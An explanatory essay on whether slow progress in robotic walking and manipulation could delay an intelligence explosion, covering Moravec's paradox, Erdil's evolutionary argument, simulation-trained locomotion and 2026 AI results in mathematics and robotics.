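# Could hard-to-learn physical skills such as walking delay an intelligence explosion?

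## What would have to be true for physical skill to delay an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI improving AI. Researchers disagree about whether one will occur and how fast it would go. One reason to doubt a fast one is that machines have gained their abilities in a lopsided order. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Less than two weeks later, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin 2026) reported that robots were at last working out how to fold a single towel. Robots are better at locomotion (moving a body through the world) than at manipulation (handling objects with hands or grippers).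 Humanoid robots can sprint and throw punches, but Robohub's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026) describes laundry as the real test. Newman (2026) observes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that nearly all the visible progress in AI has come in work that can be done inside a computer.

Slow progress in robotics could delay an intelligence explosion if improving AI requires physical work at some point. Otherwise, software could improve rapidly even while robots still struggle to fold towels.

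### Good's argument and the two loops

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

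Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, not physical ones. His argument requires even less, because it depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. An AI that excelled at AI research but was mediocre at everything else could also set off an intelligence explosion.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated it as an open question whether the gains from an AI's work on improving AI would be large enough to produce further gains. He illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, which went critical in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a reactor causes fissions that produce an average of *k* new neutrons, so *N* neutrons become *N* × *k*ⁿ after *n* generations. The number of neutrons shrinks toward zero if *k* is below one and keeps growing if *k* is above one. In Chicago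 *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

The growth was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, *k* was only 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going, so their delay limited how fast the whole pile could grow. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast for the same gain per generation. Yudkowsky disclaims any argument by analogy from uranium to minds, but the example still shows that a small, slow and necessary ingredient can set the speed of a whole loop.

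AI could use its abilities to improve AI further in two ways. In the *software loop*, AI develops better algorithms and training methods while the stock of chips stays the same. To close this loop fully, AI would have to handle the entire development cycle. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this cycle as everything from choosing research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new systems. In the *hardware loop*, AI and robots produce more chips, power and machines. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, imagine robot factories that build more and better robot factories, with the extra energy and computing power used to improve AI.

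Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical process to start after the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly at first. This is partly because a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, but would need years to manufacture millions of humanoid robots even after perfecting one. Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction when he calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains on short timescales, without first having to build new chip factories.

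### Why "human-level" is not one date

Physical skill could delay an intelligence explosion only if AI's abilities arrive at different times. In practice they arrive years apart, an unevenness that people in the field call jaggedness, though forecasters often write as if AI will reach human level in everything at once. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the usual definition of artificial general intelligence has shifted over a few years from AI that can do everything a human can do to AI that can do nearly all the *cognitive* tasks. If no machine could be trusted to fix a sink, a system could still meet this much narrower definition, but not the older one.

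Tom Davidson estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them, as Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains. This measures what AI is capable of, whether or not firms have adopted it. The end of that period depends on the jobs that are hardest to automate, which may have nothing to do with AI research. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, expects AI to take over the abstract parts of research, including AI research, before it can do the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. The timing of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on when AI has the last of the abilities that the feedback loop needs, rather than on when it can do everything.

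### The four premises of the delay argument

The argument that physical skill will delay an intelligence explosion has four premises:

1. Some abilities that humans find easy are hard for AI.
2. The feedback loop needs at least one of those abilities.
3. Nothing can stand in for that ability, whether human labour, simulation or some other workaround.
4. AI improves at that ability slowly.

Premise 1 is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines find some things humans do easily, such as seeing and walking, harder than things humans find difficult, such as mathematics. The roboticist Hans Moravec attributed this to evolution, which has had far longer to refine the older skills. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considers the paradox "neither true nor useful". If he is right, there is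 no general reason to expect physical skill to come late, and the argument loses its first premise.

The paradox alone does not show that physical skill would delay an intelligence explosion, because machines can be bad at things that play no part in the loop. An AI that cannot taste soup makes a poor cook, but that does not make it worse at designing AI. Physical skill can be needed indirectly, though, which makes premise 2 harder to dismiss than it looks. Toner describes a senior scientist in a chemistry laboratory who could advise a younger colleague over a video call without touching the apparatus. His job looks cognitive, but his advice draws on decades of hands-on tinkering, and Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI without that experience giving advice as good.

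Premise 3 fails if somebody or something else can do the physical part. An AI that cannot replace a broken server can ask a technician to do it. Davidson and Hadshar describe a stage of "AI-directed human labour", in which manual workers carry phones with cameras and microphones and AI advises them in real time. They expect this stage before fully automated factories because it requires advances in cognitive ability alone. Simulation might also replace some physical work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop on automating AI research, says that many robotics tasks already allow training in simulation, but that it is unclear how far the method will extend to other fields. Engineers can also change the task. For example, a robot does not need to climb stairs in a warehouse with flat floors.

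As for premise 4, an ability that is hard for AI today could still arrive in time to prevent a delay, and the loop may even speed its arrival. Some experts described by Toner and colleagues expect early automation to speed up research so much that the remaining obstacles are soon overcome. Others suspect that the tasks AI is now taking over are unusually easy to specify and check. If so, fast progress on them brings researchers to the next obstacle sooner.

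A little notation shows how the premises depend on one another. For each ability *i* that the loop needs, let *tᵢ* be the date when AI acquires it and *sᵢ* the date when an adequate stand-in is available. The loop can start at

*T* = the largest, over all needed abilities *i*, of min(*tᵢ*, *sᵢ*).

The loop can start only once AI or a substitute can supply each ability it needs. Suppose, with invented dates, that AI learns to write research code in year 1, to judge which experiments are worth running in year 4, and to handle equipment in year 10. If the loop needs all three and nothing can substitute for AI, it starts in year 10, and physical skill has delayed it by six years. If human technicians can handle the equipment from the outset, or the loop never needs anyone to handle equipment, it starts in year 4 and physical skill causes no delay. Physical skill also causes no delay if AI learns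 to handle equipment in year 3, however difficult that was, because the loop still can't start until AI can judge experiments in year 4. "Slowly" in premise 4 therefore means later than everything else the loop requires.

The formula treats a substitute as either adequate or not, though real substitutes vary in how well they work. A human technician may be good enough to get the loop started but still be the slowest part of it once it is running.

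### Three versions of the argument

The hard ability could enter the loop at different places, and the weak point of the argument moves accordingly.

AI research itself might require physical skill, perhaps because laboratories need manual work or because good research judgement depends on experience with the physical world. Such a requirement would directly limit the software loop. The weak point is premise 2, the claim that physical skill is needed, since so much of AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers. Erdil accepts Moravec's paradox but infers from it that AI research is among the work that AI will automate early.

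The need for physical skill might instead limit the growth of computing power. Producing more chips, power stations and data centres clearly takes physical work. Premise 3 is the doubtful step, because humans already build all of these and could continue to do so under the direction of AI. A shortage of new chips would also delay an explosion only if better software could not get far without them, since the software loop can by definition run on existing chips.

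The remaining version does not depend on robots. It claims that long-horizon competence, the ability to finish a long piece of work and correct errors along the way, is hard for machines for the same reason walking is. Erdil made this case in a conversation from about spring 2025 (Erdil and Barnett, *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*). He reasoned that when nearly everyone is competent at something and people differ little in it, evolution has probably optimised the ability heavily, and machines will probably struggle to match it. He thought this applied to agency, long-term planning and adapting plans when circumstances change. His example was Claude playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude had seen many written walkthroughs and could have given a stuck human player good advice, yet it took something like 72 hours to find its way out of one area, Mt Moon.

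The model in that example is long out of date, but the reasoning has held up better, and this version of the argument is in some ways the most serious of the three. Research projects are long, so the loop needs the ability to persist through them. People could supply the persistence that AI lacks, but only at human speed. It is still unclear whether walking and long projects are hard for the same reason, and whether AI is improving slowly at long projects. The main evidence against slow improvement is the rapid growth of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a stated probability.

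### A later start, a slower rise and a ceiling

People who say that physical skill will "hold back" AI can mean three different things. They may mean that an intelligence explosion would start later but proceed at the same speed, that it would start on time but proceed more slowly, or that it would start on time and proceed at normal speed until AI's lack of physical skill stopped it.

The formula for *T* describes a later start but doesn't determine how fast the rise that follows would be. Waiting could even make the rise steeper. Companies would presumably keep buying chips in the meantime, so AI would have more computing power to use when the last missing ability arrived.

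A slower rise is the more likely result when a stand-in exists but cannot keep up. Toner and colleagues connect this case with Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less as the other parts become the limit. If a fraction *f* of the work stays at its old pace, the whole can never go more than 1/*f* times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, five of which a technician spends on equipment. If AI cuts the other 95 days to nothing, the project still takes five days, a twentyfold gain that better AI cannot increase until something changes in those five days. That would still be an enormous acceleration, so a real bottleneck of this kind can leave the world with very little time to adjust. Growth could also start slowly and speed up later. Davidson and Hadshar expect the physical economy to lag at first, but think the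 amount of physical labour could ultimately double in days or weeks.

AI could hit a ceiling, a level of ability it does not get past, without any physical bottleneck. In what Yudkowsky calls the "intelligence fizzle", each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power, the easy discoveries run out, and self-improvement gradually stops. For physical skill to impose a permanent ceiling, machines would have to never acquire it, and no substitute could ever be good enough. Davidson and Hadshar see no technological reason to expect that, since human bodies are proof that human-level physical ability is possible.

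## Why is mathematics easier for machines than walking or grasping?

Hans Moravec set out his paradox in the 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or in intelligence tests, but that a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move was "difficult or impossible" to give them (reprinted in the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, as Erdil points out, but software did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s.

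Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, move and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did so badly tended to die. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", resting on much older skills that work unconsciously. On this view, mathematics seems difficult because human brains are bad at it, not because it is especially difficult in itself.

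The computer scientist Marvin Minsky came to a similar view by trying to build a robot. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert connected a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer so that it could stack children's blocks. *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, describes the hundreds of small programs this took. Some found the edges of the blocks, and others recognised the hand or confirmed by touch that a block was where it appeared to be. The robot also needed a way to avoid taking blocks out of the tower it was building.

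Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best", and turning a corner on foot is one of his examples. A walker who simply took a longer step on one side, the way one turns a rowing boat, would topple towards the outside of the curve. People instead start to fall towards the inside and catch themselves on the next step, without noticing. This lack of awareness makes them poor judges of which of their abilities are simple, and it means they can't describe the skill well enough for a programmer to code it.

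### Erdil's version of the evolutionary argument

A skill is not hard for machines to copy just because it evolved long ago. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. In December 2024, Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, tried to repair Moravec's explanation by asking what evolution could have passed on.

The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Recording the strength of each one in a single byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each can carry two bits, so it holds about 750 megabytes (Erdil's figure is 400 megabytes). The record would be more than 100,000 times too big for the genome, and humans share a good part of it with plants, which have no brains. So genes cannot specify what a person knows, connection by connection. They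 can specify the layout of the brain, the rules by which it learns and some basic instincts. People have to learn the rest during their lives.

Moravec wrote of a billion years of experience encoded in the brain, but the genome has no room for that much experience. People mainly inherit a very good system for learning to see and move. In Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Steve Newman guesses that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of small decisions, most of them tested by natural selection, and doubts that any language model's design reflects nearly as many.

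Erdil then estimates how much computation a human education takes. A synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he treats each firing as roughly one multiplication and one addition. The whole brain therefore performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as a single H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. A person lives for roughly a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the total is

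(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second) × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

Leading AI systems had already reached that scale when Erdil wrote, and they learned from far more data than any person sees. He holds that performance depends on computing power, data and algorithms. If AI's algorithms had also matched the brain's, AI would already have been superhuman at everything. It was not, so the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks. The brain's algorithms are not better for every task, since language models could already read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complicated questions about the text.

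Erdil expects the brain's algorithms to be best at skills that meet two conditions. The skill must be old, because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is enormously valuable to bacteria, can take hundreds of generations to spread in a laboratory. Being better at the skill must also have helped animals survive and reproduce. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication is old, but being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it, so he thinks selection for it became strong only once human culture began to develop rapidly. General reasoning is valuable but too new to meet the first condition.

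Erdil's argument is somewhat circular. It requires that evolution kept finding better designs for the old skills, rather than reaching a good one early and stopping. His evidence that better designs exist is that AI performs poorly at some tasks, which is also what he wants to explain. He grants that this evidence is not decisive. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also uncertain. Newman suspects that a synapse is considerably more complex than a connection in an artificial network. If he is right, some of what looks like a better algorithm may just be more computation.

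### What a small spread between people reveals

Nobody can observe how strongly natural selection acted on a skill in the distant past, so Erdil proposes estimating it from how much people differ at the skill. Selection tends to remove variation in traits that matter a great deal, so a small gap between the typical person and the best is a sign of heavy optimisation. For example, no healthy person has a metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another.

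Chess is the clearest case of a large spread in human ability. In a conversation with Matthew Barnett, Erdil says that improving chess programs from the level of an average club player to that of a world champion took about 100,000 times as much computing power and software progress. Yet the two players' brains are about the same size and use about the same energy. A gap that large suggests that evolution never optimised people for chess. Barnett contrasts chess with assembling IKEA furniture, which most people can do about equally well, though some tire of it sooner.

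The proxy also explains why the paradox is surprising. People judge how hard a task is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else. Picking up a cup looks easy because most people do it about equally well.

Erdil says the comparison should hold training time fixed, which is difficult. Nearly everyone walks every day from infancy, while most people barely play chess. Walking ability might vary as much as chess ability if some people had spent only a few hundred hours walking. A small spread can also come from how people measure success, since a bookshelf is either standing or not, while a chess rating has no obvious upper limit. Erdil treats the proxy as one signal among many, and it isn't reliable enough to count for much more than that.

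From this reasoning, Erdil expected AI to wholly or partly automate software engineering, novels, musical composition, digital art, and the abstract parts of mathematics and scientific research early. He added much of what senior managers do remotely, because managers differ so widely in ability, though he expected people to keep the jobs themselves for social and legal reasons. His ordering has held up well for mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, observed that language models could solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but could not write down the answers with a pencil. The argument ranks skills by difficulty but does not predict when AI will acquire them, and Erdil's timing was less accurate. He told Barnett that he had been too pessimistic about mathematics and had expected AI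 to take perhaps twice as long to reach gold-medal standard.

### Narayanan's fact-check

Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has tested the pattern. A proper test would score a fair sample of tasks by how hard each is for people and for AI, then plot the results. If the paradox held, tasks easier for people would tend to be harder for AI.

He thinks researchers see this pattern because they ignore half of the chart. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and programmers solve thousands of them unnoticed. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers tend to leave them alone. The tasks on which people and machines differ attract attention, either because human ability shows that a solution exists or because the machine's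 advantage is useful. Anyone who looks only at those tasks will find that the ones that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa, whether or not this pattern holds for tasks in general.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that machines find easy. The programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed worlds with fixed rules, but failed in open-ended ones, where reasoning depends on common sense. Abstract reasoning may be impossible to learn without the older abilities it builds on. AI's recent success in mathematics is evidence against the broadest version of this doubt, since solving olympiad problems takes more than those programs could do. But mathematics also has fixed rules, so success there is weaker evidence that machines can reason well about law or business strategy.

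His best counterexample is vision, once a standard case of Moravec's paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, AI suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but they lacked the hardware, and nobody had yet thought of using graphics chips for AI. An observer in 2010 who relied on the evolutionary argument would have had no warning of this improvement.

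Much of Erdil's argument still holds. Narayanan's complaint about sampling is an objection to the slogan that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines, which Erdil does not believe. He thinks that brains and artificial neural networks work in similar ways, and that the same tasks would tend to be hard for both people and machines if evolution had not favoured some skills over others. Judging brightness would be a problem for his argument only if it implied that every evolutionarily old skill is hard for machines. It doesn't, because a task can be so simple that a better algorithm gains nothing.

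Vision is a stronger counterexample to Erdil's evolutionary argument. Even if he is right that evolution gave people excellent algorithms for seeing, machines caught up at recognising objects by using cruder methods with enough images and computing power. A better human algorithm therefore means that machines need more practice than people, which delays them only if practice is scarce or expensive. Erdil partly accepts this, since he also expects AI to master a task sooner when it can learn from much more data than a person could see. The evolutionary argument is a fair guide to which tasks machines will learn inefficiently, but whether they also learn them late depends on the data and practice available.

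### Data, checking and simulation

Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. Language models learned from an enormous amount of text that people had already written for other reasons. Hardly anyone writes down how to move an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can put it into words. The skills that Minsky observed people are least aware of are therefore also missing from the web. Machines learned to recognise objects more easily because people can name what is in a picture, and the web is full of captions and labels.

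The company tested its model on household challenges devised by the roboticist Benjie Holson, such as using a key and turning a sock inside out. The model had already been trained on a wide range of robot tasks. Engineers trained it further on data collected for each challenge, usually less than nine hours' worth, and the robots then succeeded 52% of the time on average. The company gave the same extra training to an ordinary image and text model with no robot experience, which never completed a task and on average got only 9% of the way through. The company has an interest in this conclusion, and its robots were far from reliable, but the contrast is what we would expect if a shortage of data were holding robots back. Holson had expected his challenges to remain unsolved for years, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, but the company completed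 11 of the 15 within months.

Checking matters because a machine can also make its own data by trying things, provided it can find out which attempts worked. A chess program can play millions of games and learn each result immediately. Narayanan suggests that a lack of such feedback, rather than biology, may limit AI's reasoning in other fields. No system can write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate feedback on which are good. Mathematics is closer to chess, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

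Robots can practise too, but real-world practice is slow and breaks things. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) warned in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* that extensive trial and error can damage a legged robot, and they worked on a method that needed fewer trials. The alternative is to practise in simulation, where falls do no damage and thousands of robots can practise at once. A good simulator both generates data and checks the results, since the program that calculates how the robot moves can also score the movement.

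### How a simulated robot learns to walk

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,096 copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on one graphics chip. A single neural network controlled all the copies. Fifty times a second, it received each robot's speed, tilt and joint positions, along with 108 measurements of the ground nearby, and returned a target position for every joint.

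The simulator scored each robot at every step. Robots gained points mainly for moving at the commanded speed and in the commanded direction, with a small bonus for longer strides. They lost points for jerky movements, wasted effort and knocking their knees against things. The researchers did not specify which leg to move when. After 24 steps, or about half a second, the learning algorithm pooled 98,304 samples from all the robots and adjusted the network to make high-scoring movements more likely. A second network, called a critic, estimated the points still to come, so the algorithm could judge early movements before the walk ended.

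The researchers repeated this 1,500 times. Each robot walked for about 12 minutes of simulated time, and together they accumulated 34 days of practice in under 20 minutes of real time. Learning to walk on flat ground took less than four minutes. Earlier projects that taught four-legged robots to cross rough terrain had needed 12 to 120 hours of training.

The training adjusted the difficulty for each robot automatically. A robot that crossed its patch of ground moved up to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the required distance moved down. Step height increased from 5 to 20 centimetres across the levels. Robots that finished the hardest level returned to a random one so that the network kept its ability to handle easier ground. After 500 rounds the robots could cross slopes and walk down stairs. Climbing stairs took longer, but after 1,000 rounds they had reached the top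 level on every kind of terrain.

A network trained in a simulator may exploit the simulator's errors and then fail on a real robot. Rudin and colleagues guarded against this by varying the ground's friction, adding noise to the sensor readings and shoving the simulated robots every ten seconds. The robot's motors were too complicated to simulate directly, so the team used another neural network to imitate them. The real ANYmal robot then walked up and down stairs without further training. It was less robust than in simulation, mostly because its laser scanner produced an imperfect map of the ground, and the researchers had to lower its top speed to 0.6 metres a second.

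The method also worked in simulation for Cassie, a two-legged robot, once the team added a reward for standing on one foot. Speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many humanoids able to do backflips still struggled with stairs. But training had become fast enough that a laboratory could make several failed attempts and still teach a robot to walk the same day.

### Why hands are harder to simulate than legs

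Rudin and colleagues mention that OpenAI needed up to 14 days to train a robot hand to turn a block, and several months to train one to solve a Rubik's cube. Those projects used older, slower simulators, so their training times exaggerate how much harder hands are to train than legs. Still, faster simulators have not made hands as easy to train as legs.

A walking robot mostly touches the ground, which doesn't move, and only with its feet, so Rudin and colleagues could leave most of the robot's body out of the collision calculations. A hand touches an object in several places at once, and the object moves, tips or bends in response. *DexArena* (2026), which introduces simulated tests for robot hands, reports that small errors in shape, friction or motor behaviour can disrupt these contacts. A robot can usually stay upright when a foot lands a few millimetres out of place, but it may drop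 a screw if a fingertip misses by that much.

*One Demonstration, Many Objects* (2026) describes robot hands that were trained in simulation to open a box and then tested on a real one. With one older training method, the fingers touched the box in the wrong place, and with another they lined up better with the lid but pressed too lightly to open it. The paper's own method, which focused on contact, lost less of its ability outside simulation, though a box with a curved lip on its lid still caused trouble.

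Touch is another difficulty, because people rely heavily on it to fasten a nut and simulators reproduce it badly. Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, worked around this by training a robot hand in stages. The hand learned the basic finger movements on simplified objects in simulation, then used them to collect data, including touch-sensor readings, with real nuts and screws. This worked better than moving straight from simulation to reality, but it still required some slow practice in the real world.

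Manipulation is also harder to score than walking. According to *Sumo* (2026), rewards for walking have become fairly standard, but for other tasks engineers often have to adjust the reward, retrain and test on the robot repeatedly. The objects a robot might handle are also too varied for a simulator to cover easily, so *Sumo* credits most real-world success in manipulation to human demonstrations, which are expensive to collect. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), however, describes simulation's potential for hands as underrated and presents a method, partly inspired by work on legged robots, that models touch and motors more accurately.

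If robots first learn the skills that are easiest to practice in simulation, they should learn to walk before they learn to handle objects, and they have. Under Moravec's rule that older skills are harder to reproduce, walking should have come second, because animals walked on four legs long before primates had dexterous hands. A defender of the rule could reply that selection acted especially strongly on hands in our own ancestors, or that two-legged walking is recent. Either reply might be true, but each adds an assumption that the simulation explanation doesn't need.

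### Where long projects fit

The claim that AI will struggle with long projects for the same reason that it struggled with walking depends on which of these explanations is right. Erdil makes the claim on evolutionary grounds, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged in April 2025. Patel argued that long-term planning separates people from other animals, so it evolved recently and AI should acquire it quickly. Erdil replied that animals already pursue long-term goals, and that humans added language and culture, which let them learn from one another. Patel countered that a lion stalks gazelles because evolution gave it that goal, and would do badly if moved to the Sahara and told to hunt lizards. Erdil answered that the genome has too little room for detailed instructions about gazelles, and that a person without the relevant experience would do only slightly better than the lion.

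Newman and Erdil may both be right, about different abilities. Chasing one gazelle for an afternoon is an old skill, but running a six-month research project towards a goal that none of our ancestors had may be a different one. Newman suggests that evolution may never have optimised people for month-long projects, in which case AI could overtake them as it did at chess. Erdil's own proxy for how heavily evolution optimised an ability is ambiguous here. Almost everyone can carry out an ordinary plan and adapt it when something goes wrong, which suggests heavy optimisation. But people differ enormously in how well they run large organisations, which is why he put much of senior management on his list of work that AI would take over early.

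A shortage of data is a clearer reason to expect difficulty. The web has many finished papers and programs but far fewer records of the months of failed attempts behind them. Claude's trouble in *Pokémon Red* fits this explanation because the model had far more advice than practice. Physical Intelligence draws the same distinction for physical skills, which a student can begin to learn from an expert's instructions but still has to practise.

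Long projects provide even less feedback. Newman estimates that a model learns roughly one bit from each attempt at a practice task, which is whether it succeeded. This is tolerable when an attempt takes a minute, but very slow when it takes a month. The simulated ANYmal robots received about 147 million scores in 20 minutes, each for a fiftieth of a second of walking. Developers can run many long projects in parallel, and an AI may finish a month of human work much sooner than a person would, but neither helps much if nobody can tell whether the result was good. Dividing a project into short tasks and checking each one would give more feedback, though Newman points out that what a worker learns from each part of a large project changes how the rest should be done.

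Walking became teachable because a simulator could judge every step as it happened, and long projects are almost the opposite in this respect. If lack of feedback is the main reason AI struggles with long projects, it should improve quickly at those a computer can run and check, such as some kinds of software, and more slowly at those whose success depends on human judgement or takes months to become clear. If evolution is the main reason, automatic checking should help much less, and AI should have trouble staying on course even in long projects that a computer can score.

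## How wide is the gap between mathematics and physical skill today?

In the second half of 2026, AI settled several of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out as numbers get larger but follow no simple pattern. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis limits how large such errors can get.

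Riemann's statement uses the zeta function, which for values of *s* above 1 is the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to the complex numbers and ask where it equals zero. It does so at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis, as stated in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), is that all the other zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2. If they do, the error in the estimated number of primes below *x* grows no faster than roughly √*x* × ln *x*, which is close to the best possible.

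Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, released the proof on 20 November without an ordinary paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematical arguments so precisely that a computer can check every step. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

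Volunteers checked the proof within a day. As the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains, experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

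A human-written draft proof released the same day, Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page manuscript, shows how unusual this is. Torres recounts that readers using AI reported problems in it within hours. Four days later, mathematicians were still working through it. Experts take months to judge an argument in prose, while a computer can check one written in Lean almost at once, even if nobody yet understands why it works.

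### A sphere that is not smooth in the usual way

The second result concerns the four-dimensional sphere. An ordinary sphere is a two-dimensional surface because two coordinates, latitude and longitude, specify any position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the corresponding surface in five-dimensional space, and specifying a position on it takes four coordinates.

Two spaces can be the same in a looser or a stricter sense, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains. They are topologically the same if a continuous map matches their points one to one and the reverse map is also continuous. They are smoothly the same if some map of this kind is smooth in both directions, with no kinks or sudden vertical slopes. The function *y* = *x*³ is continuous in both directions but not smooth in both, because its reverse, the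 cube root, becomes vertical at zero. One failed map doesn't show that two spaces differ, because another might work, so a mathematician has to rule out every possible map.

In 1982 Michael Freedman proved the topological version of the Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The smooth version is the further claim that any smooth space topologically equivalent to the standard four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth version by constructing an exotic sphere, which is topologically but not smoothly equivalent to the standard one.

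The disproof relies on invariants, quantities that must agree whenever two spaces are equivalent. If an invariant differs, the spaces are not equivalent, so nobody has to check the possible smooth maps between them one by one. The model found two routes to the result. One uses a method that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop, and the other counts monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics. Only the monopole route has a Lean proof so far. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, invites readers to use their own AIs to formalise the other.

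The Lean proof gives one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. It does not cover the papers' further conclusion that infinitely many exotic spheres exist.

### What the mathematics says about timing

Informed people did not expect this. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. OpenAI had solved another of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September, but experienced forecasters still gave only a 10% chance that AI would solve one more before the end of the year. No language model had resolved even a moderately famous problem until May, exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement.

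People still contributed to some of this work. Torres cites an account in *Quanta Magazine* of Alpöge guiding Claude through months of repeated attempts, so the Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone than of what it can do with an expert's help. By contrast, most of the results in a large batch that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

Williams also suggests that the ability behind these proofs may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The feedback explanation of Moravec's paradox predicts success in mathematics, and we can infer little from that success about how soon AI will master work that nobody can score automatically.

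### Robots now outrun people

Robots' physical skills have also improved. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, had 2,056 robots from 666 teams. The number of teams had more than doubled in a year, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026).

A robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at a competition's opening ceremony, beating Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. The same model ran 8.86 seconds three days later and 8.64 in the final, according to ABC News' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). Robots also beat the men's records for 400 metres, 1,500 metres and the high jump, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026), though they competed in separate categories and under different conditions.

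Humanoid robots can also run longer distances. In April, one from the Chinese company Honor ran a half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57 minutes 20 seconds. It navigated by itself, without remote control.

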